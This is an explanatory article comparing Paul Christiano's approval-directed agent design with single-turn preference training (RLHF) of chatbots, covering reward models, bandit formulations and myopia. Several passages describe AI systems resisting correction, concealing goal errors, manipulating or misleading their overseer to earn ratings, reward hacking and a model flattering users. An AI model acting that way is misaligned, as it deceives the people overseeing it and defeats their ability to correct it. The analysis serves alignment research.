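# Single-turn preference training as myopic approval maximization

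## Approval-directed agents and training on single responses

An approval-directed agent is a hypothetical AI system that chooses actions by predicting how highly a particular person, its overseer, would rate each one. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), proposed the design in 2014 as an alternative to machines that pursue goals. In single-turn preference training, which AI companies use on chatbots, a language model writes one reply to a prompt, a second network scores the reply by how much people would probably prefer it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The episode, the stretch of behaviour over which the algorithm adds up rewards, ends with that reply.

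Approval-directed agents and training on single responses both use someone's opinion of a single action to guide behavior. The two also share some history. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), researchers often cite a 2017 paper by Christiano and others as a founding work of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that includes preference training.

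### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano explained his design with two characters, a human called Hugh and a machine called Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give to every available option if Hugh considered it at length. Then it takes the option with the highest expected rating. If R(a) stands for Hugh's considered rating of action a, Arthur's choice is

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}[R(a)]$$

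where the expectation covers Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would think. Hugh need not be in the room, and he need never have rated a similar action before, because Arthur works from a prediction of his judgement.

A goal-directed agent instead maximizes the value of the outcome that its action leads to. Christiano illustrates the difference with chess. An agent that wants to win should play good moves even when Hugh cannot see why they are good, whereas Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think are good. If a queen sacrifice wins by force in thirty moves, the goal-directed agent plays it, but Arthur does so only if Hugh would approve of it given time to think. Christiano advised that Hugh rate one action above another when he expects it to have better consequences, so the system can still look ahead, but only through Hugh's judgment.

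The size of the ratings matters as well as their order, as another of Christiano's examples shows. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Suppose Hugh always gives the best option a 1 and everything else a 0. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives despite the risk. Suppose instead that Hugh gives the detour 0.995 when the bridge is sound, because a detour is only slightly worse. The detour's expected rating is now just over 0.995, so Arthur takes the detour.

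### Why approval rather than outcomes

Much of Christiano's case for the design was that it would fail gracefully, as he put it, meaning that people could notice and correct mistakes in it. If Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals after a glance, Arthur will behave half-heartedly, and Hugh will soon notice unless he has been approving actions that hide the problem. A machine with a slightly wrong goal is worse because it has a reason to conceal the error and resist correction.

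He also thought the design locks in very little. A goal-directed machine may never correct a mistaken goal, a poor decision theory (its rule for choosing under uncertainty) or poor prior beliefs. Arthur makes few such commitments. In an unforeseen case, it does whatever Hugh would most approve of, which could include changing its own reasoning or accepting a different overseer. Christiano applied the same reasoning to shutdown in a follow-up essay on Arbital, *Abstract approval-direction*. He considered an agent that has firm instructions to shut down but believes it could serve its users better by carrying on. If the user would rate shutting down more highly, the agent shuts down, whatever it believes about its own usefulness.

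In the same essay, Christiano argued that an overseer needs to know less to judge an action than to set a goal for the long-term future. Setting such a goal requires deciding which futures are good, and he doubted that anybody could do this without first becoming a far wiser and stranger person. In his example of judging an action, an AI chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given the AI's evidence, thinking for at least as long as the AI can, but doesn't have to find out where the diamond is. People can carry out this kind of reflection and use the results as training data, which they can't do for judgements about the next billion years.

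Approval direction limits performance. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decision. In chess, this would be a severe handicap against a strong engine. Christiano replied that the overseer can improve along with the agent, because Hugh can consult AI assistants and a modest overseer can approve switching to a more capable one. He wrote that it was an open question whether this process would leave Hugh well enough informed to judge a very capable Arthur.

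The graceful-failure argument is persuasive for an overseer who is lazy or muddled, but less so for one who can be fooled. An agent that searches hard enough for highly rated actions may find some whose description alone misleads the overseer. Christiano acknowledged this problem in the Arbital essay and reported that some researchers regard it as fatal. He also worried about the words "at length", because a person who thinks about a question for a very long time may end up with different priorities, so he preferred to imagine Hugh after a few hours at his desk on an ordinary day.

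### Christiano's version with reinforcement learning

The 2014 proposal left open how a machine would know Hugh's ratings. Christiano considered several possibilities, including a system that answers questions in plain English, which a programmer could ask about Hugh, and a learner that sees only labelled examples of what Hugh approved. He was less comfortable with the second. He later came to think that approval-direction could work for systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network in small steps. He said that learning from examples was the closest match to this among his original cases.

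He then wrote down a concrete scheme. It assumes a strong algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward at the end of each episode, and shifts toward whatever earned more. When the system needs to act, the learner proposes an action. Usually the system carries it out, but with some small probability a human operator instead receives a description of the action and scores it between −1 and 1. Before scoring, the operator can use automated assistants, which work on the same principle, to look for faults in the proposal. Training pushes the learner toward the action that would score highest if the operator reviewed it. Each output earns its own score, and the learner isn't trained to raise the scores of later ones.

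Christiano stressed that a programmer could write this code immediately, but he expected it to perform badly in most domains, mainly because the system would have to explain its actions. It is easier to train a drone to fly well than to train it to explain to a human operator why a particular motor command is right, and an operator who does not understand the command cannot score it sensibly. This is less of a problem for a chatbot, because a person can read its reply. This partly explains why language models are the natural place to look for something like Christiano's scheme in ordinary industrial use.

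### How preference training works

Preference training starts from a model that has already learned to predict text from a large body of writing. Developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning first, which trains the model to imitate good answers. Recent textbooks, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), describe much the same steps after that.

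First the developers assemble prompts, and the fine-tuned model writes two or more responses to each. People then compare the responses. Comparison suits human judges because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The judges may grade their preference on a scale of five or eight points, from strongly preferring response A to strongly preferring response B, but developers generally keep only which response won. Both responses may be wrong, in which case the label marks the one that was less wrong or clearer.

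The developers next fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a number r(x, y). The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons that also serves for ranking players from the results of their games. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,\,y_1)\, -\, r(x,\,y_2)\right)}}$$

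With equal scores, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Fitting means adjusting the network to make people's choices as probable as possible under this formula. In practice, this means minimising the negative logarithm of P for the winning response, averaged over all the comparisons.

The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the predicted preferences for that prompt unchanged, so a single score has no natural zero. The size of the gap also has a narrower meaning than Hugh's ratings had at the bridge, because it reflects how reliably people favour one response over the other. If labellers all prefer the same response because of a trivial difference in tone, the gap will be bigger than if they split over a serious difference.

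The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes new responses to a set of prompts. In this role researchers call it the policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible response. The reward model scores each response, and an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO adjusts the policy so that higher-scoring responses become more likely. The model writes a response word by word but usually receives a single reward at the end. Developers subtract from this reward a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities drift from those of the starting model, as measured by the KL divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well. Kaufmann and colleagues discuss this arrangement, with one choice and one reward, as a bandit problem.

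Companies usually run the sequence more than once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production RLHF as a continuing process in which developers revise the preference data, the reward model and the prompts as they find new failures.

### What the word "single-turn" covers

A turn is one message from the user together with the model's reply. In single-turn training, the model writes one new reply, receives a score for it, and the episode ends. The prompt often includes earlier conversation, which may be long.

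Lambert describes how this happens when developers collect data. A labeller talks with the model for a while and then normally compares two candidate replies to the final message only. Sometimes the labeller compares candidates at every turn, and the conversation continues from whichever reply won. Developers can unroll such a conversation into several training examples, so that a six-turn exchange becomes six prompts, each longer than the one before. They exclude the earlier turns from the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, so the model reads those turns but isn't trained on them. The reward model can be trained to judge replies in the same way. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an NVIDIA reward model trained to judge a pair of candidate responses given the conversation so far.

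The approach also extends to work other than conversation. *Thomson* (2026) took complete records of an AI system carrying out long research tasks and picked out pivotal decisions, such as whether to search for sources before answering. Everything up to the decision became the prompt, which was paired with a preferred and a rejected continuation. The model was then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from the comparisons themselves and needs no separate reward model. This turned a task of many steps into a set of one-step examples. The prompt in such an example can include any amount of earlier work, but the example contains nothing after the continuation.

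### Its place in current training

Preference training is no longer the last and most important step in chatbot training, though early accounts could treat it that way. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage. In such training, a program checks whether the mathematics is right or the code passes its tests, or a grader applies a list of criteria. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these methods, reports that developers often skip preference tuning altogether for reasoning and agent work.

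Several technical reports describe how developers organize training into stages. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) first on verifiable rewards, which its developers call the primary stage, then on long software-engineering tasks, and then with RLHF to improve its instruction-following, robustness and general manner. *GLM-5* (2026) followed a similar sequence, with reasoning first, then agent tasks, then a general stage meant to bring the model closer to human style. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) combined reward models, automatic checkers and signals of task success in one stage of reinforcement learning.

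*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA combined preference training with other methods. The developers ran verifiable-reward training and RLHF together, sending each sample to the matching checker or reward model. They then branched off specialised "teachers" from the resulting model. The alignment teacher, which was meant to be good at conversation, was trained mainly with RLHF, and its reward came from comparing each response with a fixed response by another company's model. The agentic teacher got no single-step training and learned from whole tasks, with up to two hours for each attempt. The developers then trained a single student to match the teachers' word-by-word probabilities on the student's own responses. In the first round, the agentic teacher supplied 35% of the prompts, the reasoning teacher 25% and the alignment teacher 20%. The alignment teacher's share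 rose to 30% in the second round, which aimed partly at chat quality. Some of the preference signal therefore reached the finished model indirectly, through a teacher.

The source of the score has also been changing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional reward models, which are trained on human annotations to output a single number. For tasks without a mechanical check, the network being trained also judges the responses, using a written rubric. The method still needs a small set of human annotations. *Rufus-Air* (2026) stays closer to the older pattern, finishing with RLHF on 75,815 prompts and a freely available Bradley-Terry reward model. It reports that the model's scores were noisy, and it excludes agentic prompts from this stage because the reward model could not judge them reliably.

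Companies that keep their models closed publish less. In 2025, OpenAI said it updates ChatGPT through supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning, but that phrase doesn't specify how the company used it. After a 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, the newsletter Interconnects argued that preference tuning remained central to current models even though reasoning was getting most of the attention. Judging by the 2026 reports, "central" is too strong for models that mostly write code or carry out tasks, but it still fairly describes the role of preference tuning in shaping how models talk to people.

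Training on single responses may play a small role in training and still have a sizable effect. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* reports a training run that used only single-turn requests and scored each reply on whether it met the request's constraints. The model gained 8.3 percentage points on a test made of multi-turn conversations. Before the run, it had tended to answer the latest message and drop what an earlier one had asked for. The run did not use human preferences, so it is indirect evidence, but it shows that scoring one reply at a time can change how a model behaves across a whole conversation.

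Christiano's safety arguments concern Arthur, an agent that takes the action its overseer would rate highest on reflection and gives no weight to later ratings. They apply to a chatbot only to the extent that its training has the features they depend on. How much of the formal structure of an approval-directed agent does single-turn preference training share?

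## The one-step objective set beside the approval-directed rule

In Christiano's version of the rule for learning from labelled examples, time runs in numbered steps. At step T, Arthur has a probabilistic model of what its sensors will show and of how Hugh would rate each possible action, and it takes

$$a_T = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{approval}_T(a)\big]$$

Arthur then records its next observation and moves to step T + 1. Hugh may rate any action at any step, including actions Arthur never took, and Arthur updates its model whenever he does.

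In single-turn preference training, developers search for a whole policy π, which covers every prompt at once. With r(x, y) for the reward model's score of response y to prompt x, they look for the policy that maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

D is a fixed collection of prompts, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the drift penalty. The logarithm is positive for a response that is more probable than it was under π₀, so the penalty reduces the policy's score for that response.

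The formula comes, with small changes of notation, from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, an early large-scale use of the method. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set β to 0.02 and ran 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 distinct prompts, so each prompt came up roughly eight times. The objective for their final models also had a third term, which rewarded the policy for continuing to assign high probability to pretraining text, because early runs had made performance worse on standard language tests. Neither this term nor the drift penalty has a counterpart in Arthur.

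The two expectations also average over different things. Arthur averages over what Hugh might think, while J averages over prompts and the policy's own random choices, and its score r(x, y) is a single number with no uncertainty. Still, both formulas assign one number to one action and have no term for the next action.

### Preference training as a contextual bandit

A decision problem with this shape is called a contextual bandit, after the slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that pay out at unknown rates. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes one round. The environment draws a context at random and shows it to the learner, the learner picks an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward that depends on both. The next round begins with a fresh draw.

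*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, writes the defining restriction as an equation. If w_t is the context in round t and a_t the action, then

$$p(w_t \mid w_{t-1},\, a_t) = p(w_t)$$

so the chance of meeting any given context is the same whatever came before it and whatever the learner did. Online advertising is a common example. The web page is the context, the advertisement is the action and a click is the reward. The advertisement that one visitor sees has no effect on which page the next visitor opens.

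Ouyang and colleagues (2022) called their set-up a bandit environment. It presented a random customer prompt, took one response, returned the reward model's score and ended the episode. This arrangement is still in use. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe single-turn training in nearly the same way in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. For one of their tasks, the prompts were conversation histories from a private set of 10,000 samples of counselling conversations.

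Kaufmann and colleagues relate the earlier stage, in which people compare responses, to the "dueling" bandit, a variant where the learner submits at least two actions for the same context and finds out only which one people preferred. Once the reward model has turned these comparisons into scores, the problem becomes an ordinary bandit with numerical rewards.

The word "bandit" here describes the environment and implies little about the learner. Bandit theorists usually want the learner to get a high total reward over many rounds, which may mean giving up reward now for information that will help later. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a standard algorithm, LinUCB, which picks the action with the highest sum of predicted reward and a bonus. The bonus is larger for actions unlike those already tried. This optimism can lose a lot of reward.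 In an example from the same text, one action always gives a reward of ½ and another always gives 0, but an optimistic learner takes the second action every time a new context appears, because its data don't yet rule out a reward of 1.

Arthur's rule has no exploration bonus. Arthur would try an action to learn something only if Hugh would approve of the experiment. The usual preference-training loop has no bonus either, since the policy just samples responses from its own probabilities, so on this point it is closer to Arthur's rule than a textbook bandit algorithm is. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, proves that even without a bonus, the loop's total loss stays bounded however long it runs, if loss counts only whether the loop has identified the best response to each prompt. The proof assumes, among other things, a minimum gap in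 reward between the best response and all the others.

### Five conditions for approval-direction

Christiano's formula includes most of what makes an agent approval-directed. The maximum is over single actions, not plans, and the quantity maximized is Hugh's considered rating. The subscript T ties the rating to the present step, so the formula does not include approval at step T + 1. "Arg max" means that Arthur takes the highest-rated option, whereas a weaker rule might only make good options more likely.

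Hugh may rate step T long after it has passed. Suppose Arthur acts on Monday and Hugh rates the action on Tuesday. An agent that cared only about the rating of Monday's action, and ignored the ratings of all its later actions, could still manipulate Hugh by choosing an action that puts him in a generous mood by Tuesday. Christiano wrote that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate these judgments, because it acts on a prediction of what Hugh will say. He conceded that the prediction depends partly on Arthur's predictions about itself, since what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now. The formula therefore needs a further condition, because it doesn't clearly exclude influence over the overseer on its own.

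This gives five conditions:

1. The overseer judges actions one at a time.
2. The score of an action is the overseer's considered rating of it.
3. The ratings of later actions carry no weight.
4. The agent does not act to change how the overseer gives later ratings.
5. The agent takes the action with the highest expected rating.

The approval-directed rule describes an agent, whereas the one-step objective J is a formula for training one, so the rule has to be compared with a hypothetical policy that does exactly what J rewards. A real model may learn other habits during training.

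### What the objective satisfies by construction

The reward model takes in one prompt and one response, so the first condition holds. Labellers look at two or more responses together, but these are alternatives for the same turn, just as Hugh's options are alternatives for the same step. Labellers don't rate a series of replies as a whole.

The third condition holds because the episode ends. In a conversation that carried on, the usual quantity to maximize would be the return,

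$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where r_t is the reward at turn t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, says how much each later reward counts. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, set up the problem of training over whole conversations in this form. If γ is zero, everything after the first term vanishes and the return is just r_t. Ending the episode after one response has the same effect on the sum.

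The multi-turn runs of Baldo and colleagues broke the third condition by changing how scores were combined into a reward. A second language model played the patient, and the policy wrote up to four replies in each conversation. The same reward model scored each reply separately, as before, but the training algorithm used the mean of the scores as the reward for all the replies together. An early reply could therefore earn credit from a good score two turns later.

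Those runs also changed the source of the conversation history. In single-turn training the history comes from a dataset, whereas in those runs the policy had to continue conversations that it had partly written. A developer could make this change without the other by letting the policy converse with a simulated user and still crediting each reply with its own score alone. The discount across turns would then be zero and the third condition would hold, but the policy's replies would help determine the prompts it met next. "One response per episode" therefore means more than "discount zero", because it also fixes where the prompts come from, and the fourth condition depends on that.

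### Prompts and raters that depend on the policy

If neither the prompts nor the raters depend on the policy, the objective also satisfies the fourth condition. In Kang's formal model, for example, prompts arrive independently from a fixed distribution, and annotators choose between responses according to an unknown rule that never changes. No response can therefore make the next prompt easier or the next rater more lenient. The reward model also scores each response as soon as it is complete, which leaves no gap, like the one between Monday and Tuesday, in which to influence the overseer. A response may still mislead the judge about its own quality, but that concerns the second condition.

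In practice, earlier models can affect the data used to train later ones. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from people using earlier versions of the same models. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that when developers repeat the sequence, each new policy can supply responses for the next round of comparisons. This dependence was mild in their project because most comparisons involved responses from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

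Kang studies a loop in which this dependence is complete for the reward model. In each round, the current policy writes the candidate responses, an annotator picks a favourite, and the developers refit the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The prompts and the annotator's taste remain independent of the policy, but the reward model now rests on comparisons among responses that earlier policies wrote. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that regularly updating the reward model violates the standard reinforcement learning assumption that the reward function stays the same. They also report that common algorithms have worked well anyway, with little or no modification.

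Prompts can also come to depend on the model's earlier replies. Jiang and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a company deploys a model, logs conversations for days or weeks, retrains the model on the log, and deploys it again. Every logged history after the first turn contains the model's own replies. If those replies tended to steer users towards easy questions, the next batch of prompts would contain more easy questions.

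Training on such a batch would not directly reward the steering, because each update still takes the prompts as given and credits a response only with its own score. Success is measured similarly in bandit theory. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* defines a learner's regret as the shortfall from the best action in each context that actually arrived. This measure leaves out how the learner's actions change later contexts, for better or worse. Its guarantee for LinUCB holds even if the contexts depend on earlier rounds, so a learner could have almost no regret while its own actions led to contexts in which even the best action earns a low reward.

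The steering could still happen as a side effect, and people could then select for it unintentionally. Jiang and colleagues suggest testing each new policy on real users and tracking results such as the number of purchases. If a company kept whichever policy sold the most, the outcomes of whole conversations would influence its choice of model, although no term in J refers to them. The formula therefore meets the fourth condition under the stated assumptions, but the rest of the development process can violate it.

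The formula doesn't settle the second and fifth conditions. A reward model predicts which of two responses a labeller would pick, and J doesn't determine how close that prediction comes to a considered rating. The drift penalty keeps the ideal policy random, so the policy doesn't always choose the highest-rated action, and Kang has to distinguish the top-ranked response from the policy's actual behaviour. In practice, developers' updates also use sampled responses and never search through all the possible ones.

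### Turns and tokens

The discount factor of zero applies between turns. Inside a single response the arrangement is almost the opposite.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe two views of the same training process. In the bandit view, the whole response is one action. In the token view, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the reward arrives only when the response is complete. InstructGPT's training used the token view for its updates. It applied the drift penalty at each token and added the reward model's score at the end. Ouyang and colleagues applied no discount when estimating each token's credit, so the score counted in full even for the first token of a response at the maximum length of a thousand tokens.

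The objective could hardly cover less than the whole response. If each token were trained only on its own immediate reward, only the drift penalty would affect the tokens before the last, and that penalty is smallest when the policy does what the starting model did. The trained model would therefore write exactly like the starting model until its final token, the only one trained to raise the score.

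Training a response's tokens jointly rewards planning within the response. A model that writes a detective story can gain by planting a clue in the second paragraph for use in the last one. A persuasive essay may do better if it opens with a concession that weakens its case at first. Joint training can also shape text that the judge never reads. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, and most reward models score only the reply. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write stories with only the reply scored, the share of its reasoning passages that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%. They suggest that habits spread to the reasoning because the final response depends on it. This is plausible, though their experiment was not designed to isolate that explanation.

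A whole response can formally be treated as one action because nothing outside the model intervenes between one token and the next. Each new state is the old text with a token added. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with conversation, where an unknown process, the user, determines what comes next. Within a response, then, choosing token by token is equivalent to choosing the whole text at once. The equivalence fails if the model calls a search engine partway through and has to react to the results. Such an episode contains several actions, even if the user sees only one reply.

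Christiano found a similar problem inside Arthur. To predict what Hugh will approve of, Arthur has to do calculations, and it might choose them because they help it predict well. That would put goal-directed behaviour inside an approval-directed agent. He proposed that Arthur could also make its internal decisions by approval, but he accepted that this stops working at some level. A program can't check whether Hugh would approve of moving a number from one register to another, because the check itself involves moving numbers between registers.

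In preference training, people rate whole responses, and the individual tokens are only steps towards a high score. A developer could instead ask people to mark individual tokens, such as a wrong date in a biography, and train on each mark with a horizon of one token. Raters would then have to judge sentences before seeing how they end, and a token that looked odd at that point might turn out to fit the rest of the sentence.

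The first and third conditions place no limit on how large an action can be. A ten-word reply and a fifty-page business plan each count as one response with one score in J. But the plan can contain parts that make sense only in combination, and the overseer has to understand all of them to rate the whole. Christiano's examples were small actions, such as a chess move or a decision to cross a bridge. An agent that gives no weight to anything after its current action is short-sighted only to the extent that its actions are short, so single-turn training resembles Arthur less as responses get longer.

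### A guess or a question

The one-step objective leaves out how a reply affects later turns. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice she must give before moving out, but doesn't say where she lives. The chatbot can guess the country and answer, or it can ask her. An overseer rates each reply from 0 to 1. The guess looks helpful and gets 0.8, but it turns out to be wrong for her country, so the chatbot has to apologize and correct it in the next turn, and the best available reply then gets only 0.3. Asking her is less satisfying at first and gets 0.6, but the next reply can be exactly right and gets 0.9.

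| First reply | Rating now | Rating next turn | One-step score | Two-turn sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Clarifying question | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The guess scores higher under the one-step objective, 0.8 to 0.6. Adding the ratings from both turns puts the question ahead, 1.5 to 1.1, and so does averaging them, as in the multi-turn runs with the simulated patient. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the guess is worth 0.8 + 0.3γ and the question 0.6 + 0.9γ. The two are equal when γ is one third, and the guess is ahead when γ is smaller.

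If Hugh's ratings were the ones in the table, Arthur would also make the choice that scores highest under the one-step objective, so in that sense the guess is not a malfunction. Baldo and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, describe this as a known drawback of training on next-turn rewards, which leads policies to favor the immediate turn even when this makes the conversation as a whole worse.

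The two-turn sum assumes that ratings from different turns share a scale. Hugh's ratings could share one if he rated carefully. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, and people compare only responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't determine what constant to add to each prompt's scores. Kang notes that this constant doesn't change the trained policy.

In the tenant's case, the guess and the question lead to different second prompts. If the reward model happened to score every response to the prompt that follows the guess 0.7 higher, the follow-up to the guess would score 1.0 instead of 0.3, and the guess would have the higher two-turn sum, 1.8 against 1.5. The one-step comparison would still be 0.8 against 0.6. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores before reinforcement learning so that responses written by labellers scored zero on average, but a single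 shift for all prompts doesn't change the offsets between them. The one-step objective therefore suits preference data, whether or not anyone wants the model to be short-sighted. It uses only the score differences between responses to the same prompt, which the data can support, whereas a sum over turns also depends on offsets between prompts, which the labellers' comparisons don't determine.

The figures 0.8 and 0.6 also depend on the overseer not thinking about the next turn. A person who considered the two replies at length might notice that the guess was likely to be wrong and rate the question higher straight away. The instructions for InstructGPT's labellers gave some support for such a rating, since they listed asking for clarification when an instruction was too confusing as an example of helpful behaviour. If the overseer rated the question 0.85, the one-step objective would favour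 it too, with no change to the formula.

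## Whether the score predicts later turns or records them

If an overseer rates a clarifying question highly because they expect it to lead to a better answer, the score for that turn includes a forecast of the next one. The training algorithm still ends the episode after one reply and adds no reward from later turns. "No credit for later turns" therefore describes how the algorithm adds up scores, but doesn't specify what the overseer bases each score on.

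Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his boiler keeps cutting out. The chatbot could tell him to call an engineer, or it could ask him to read the pressure gauge and report back, as the first of several checks. Developers could score the request to read the gauge in at least four ways, and single-turn training would run the same way with any of them.

| Basis of the score | How the request to read the gauge earns its score |
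|---|---|
| The text alone | A rater judges whether the message is clear, polite and accurate |
| A forecast | A rater judges how likely the message is to help get the boiler working |
| Simulated later turns | A program plays out the rest of the conversation before the message gets its score |
| Logged outcomes | A program uses records of past conversations to estimate how often such messages led to a working boiler |

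### Ratings that look ahead

Raters can sometimes judge a reply almost entirely from its text, as when they compare two translations of the same sentence. The request to read the gauge is harder to judge this way because it fixes nothing by itself. A rater who ignored what came next would have little reason to prefer it to any other polite question.

People usually consider later consequences when they make choices. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) points out that people buying a car may think about how it will hold up over the years, and people ordering a meal may think about how it will affect their health. A system that learns from such choices can't easily separate how much a person values the thing itself from how much they value what it leads to.

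Christiano wanted the overseer to look ahead, so he advised Hugh to rate actions by their expected consequences. A far-sighted approval rating scores the current action and includes the overseer's prediction of how useful it will be later. This lets Arthur take the first step of a long plan while giving no weight to the ratings of the other steps. It would ask the man to read his gauge because Hugh would rate that request highly, expecting the later checks to find the fault.

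*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of a preference that seems to depend on the future. An agent loses one point for every step it takes, and a rater compares two clips of two steps each, so the agent loses two points in both. In the first clip it follows the best possible route. In the second it makes poor moves that leave it four points short of the best it could have done from its starting position. A rater who counted only the points lost during the clips would have no preference, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would choose the first clip. They cite their earlier work, which found that a model based on this kind of shortfall fitted real human preferences better than one based on points within the clip.

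### Feedback as an advantage

The standard way to express this idea uses two quantities. The Q-function, written Q^π(s, a), is the expected total of present and future rewards if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows policy π. The value V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions that the policy might take in that situation. The advantage is the difference between them:

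$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

An action's advantage measures how much better or worse it is than the policy's usual behaviour. Suppose asking about the gauge has a Q-value of 0.7 and recommending an engineer has a Q-value of 0.5. If the chatbot picks each reply half the time, the policy's value is 0.6, and asking about the gauge has an advantage of +0.1. Once the chatbot always asks about the gauge, the policy's value rises to 0.7 and the advantage of asking falls to zero. A trainer whose feedback followed the advantage would praise the reply at first and then gradually stop.

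MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people give feedback like this. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats). Each participant watched three runs. In the first two, the dog behaved badly (straight through the green squares), passably (a safe but roundabout route) or well (the shortest safe route), depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the roundabout route.

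Participants in every group rated the same first step of that third run. Those who had seen a bad dog gave it an average of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen a passable dog and −10.8 from those who had seen a good dog. The bad-dog group differed significantly from each of the others. The step reached neither the goal nor a green square, so participants had to be rating where it was heading or how it compared with the dog's earlier behaviour.

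At first sight this is awkward for approval-direction, because the same action gets a different rating when the agent's habits change. But Arthur compares options available at one moment, and V^π(s) is the same for all of them. Subtracting it doesn't change which option comes out on top. The same is true when labellers compare two responses y₁ and y₂ to one prompt s:

$$A^{\pi}(s,y_1) - A^{\pi}(s,y_2) = Q^{\pi}(s,y_1) - Q^{\pi}(s,y_2)$$

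The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. If labellers' preferences follow advantages in the way the formula assumes, and their idea of π stays the same, a reward model fitted to enough comparisons will learn the Q-function up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

Absolute scores don't have this protection. MacGlashan and colleagues showed the problem by training a small wheeled robot with TAMER, an earlier system that treated each piece of feedback as an example of an action's true worth. The trainer first taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many quick rewards, and then to drive towards a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. That single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so the system lowered its estimate for staying still, and the robot drove off.

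### What happens when an algorithm adds up forecasts

TAMER came close to Arthur in another way. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone designed it to predict a trainer's feedback for each action and take the action with the highest prediction, ignoring later feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) then studied how much weight such a learner should give to future feedback in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. It found that the learner needed to discount the future heavily.

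The reason was what they called "positive circuits". People tend to give more praise than punishment. If a trainer gives one point for most steps, a dog that reaches the goal in six steps collects about six points, but one that walks in circles for a hundred steps gets about a hundred. A learner that adds up feedback over time will therefore prefer the circles, while one that considers only the next piece of feedback has no such reason to delay.

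Another remedy, besides a very short horizon, is to make the task continue after the learner reaches the goal. Knox and Stone (2014) did this with simple tasks, so reaching the goal no longer cut off praise. In several user studies, a learner that valued future feedback then did very well.

Van Roy describes a related problem in a world with three states. The agent starts in an ordinary state, where it earns nothing and usually stays for a long time. It then reaches a stepping stone, where it loses one point per step but can move on to a prize before returning to the start. If the prize gives 20 points and leaving the ordinary state takes 100 steps on average, cycling through the states earns about 0.19 points per step, whereas staying on the stepping stone loses one point per step.

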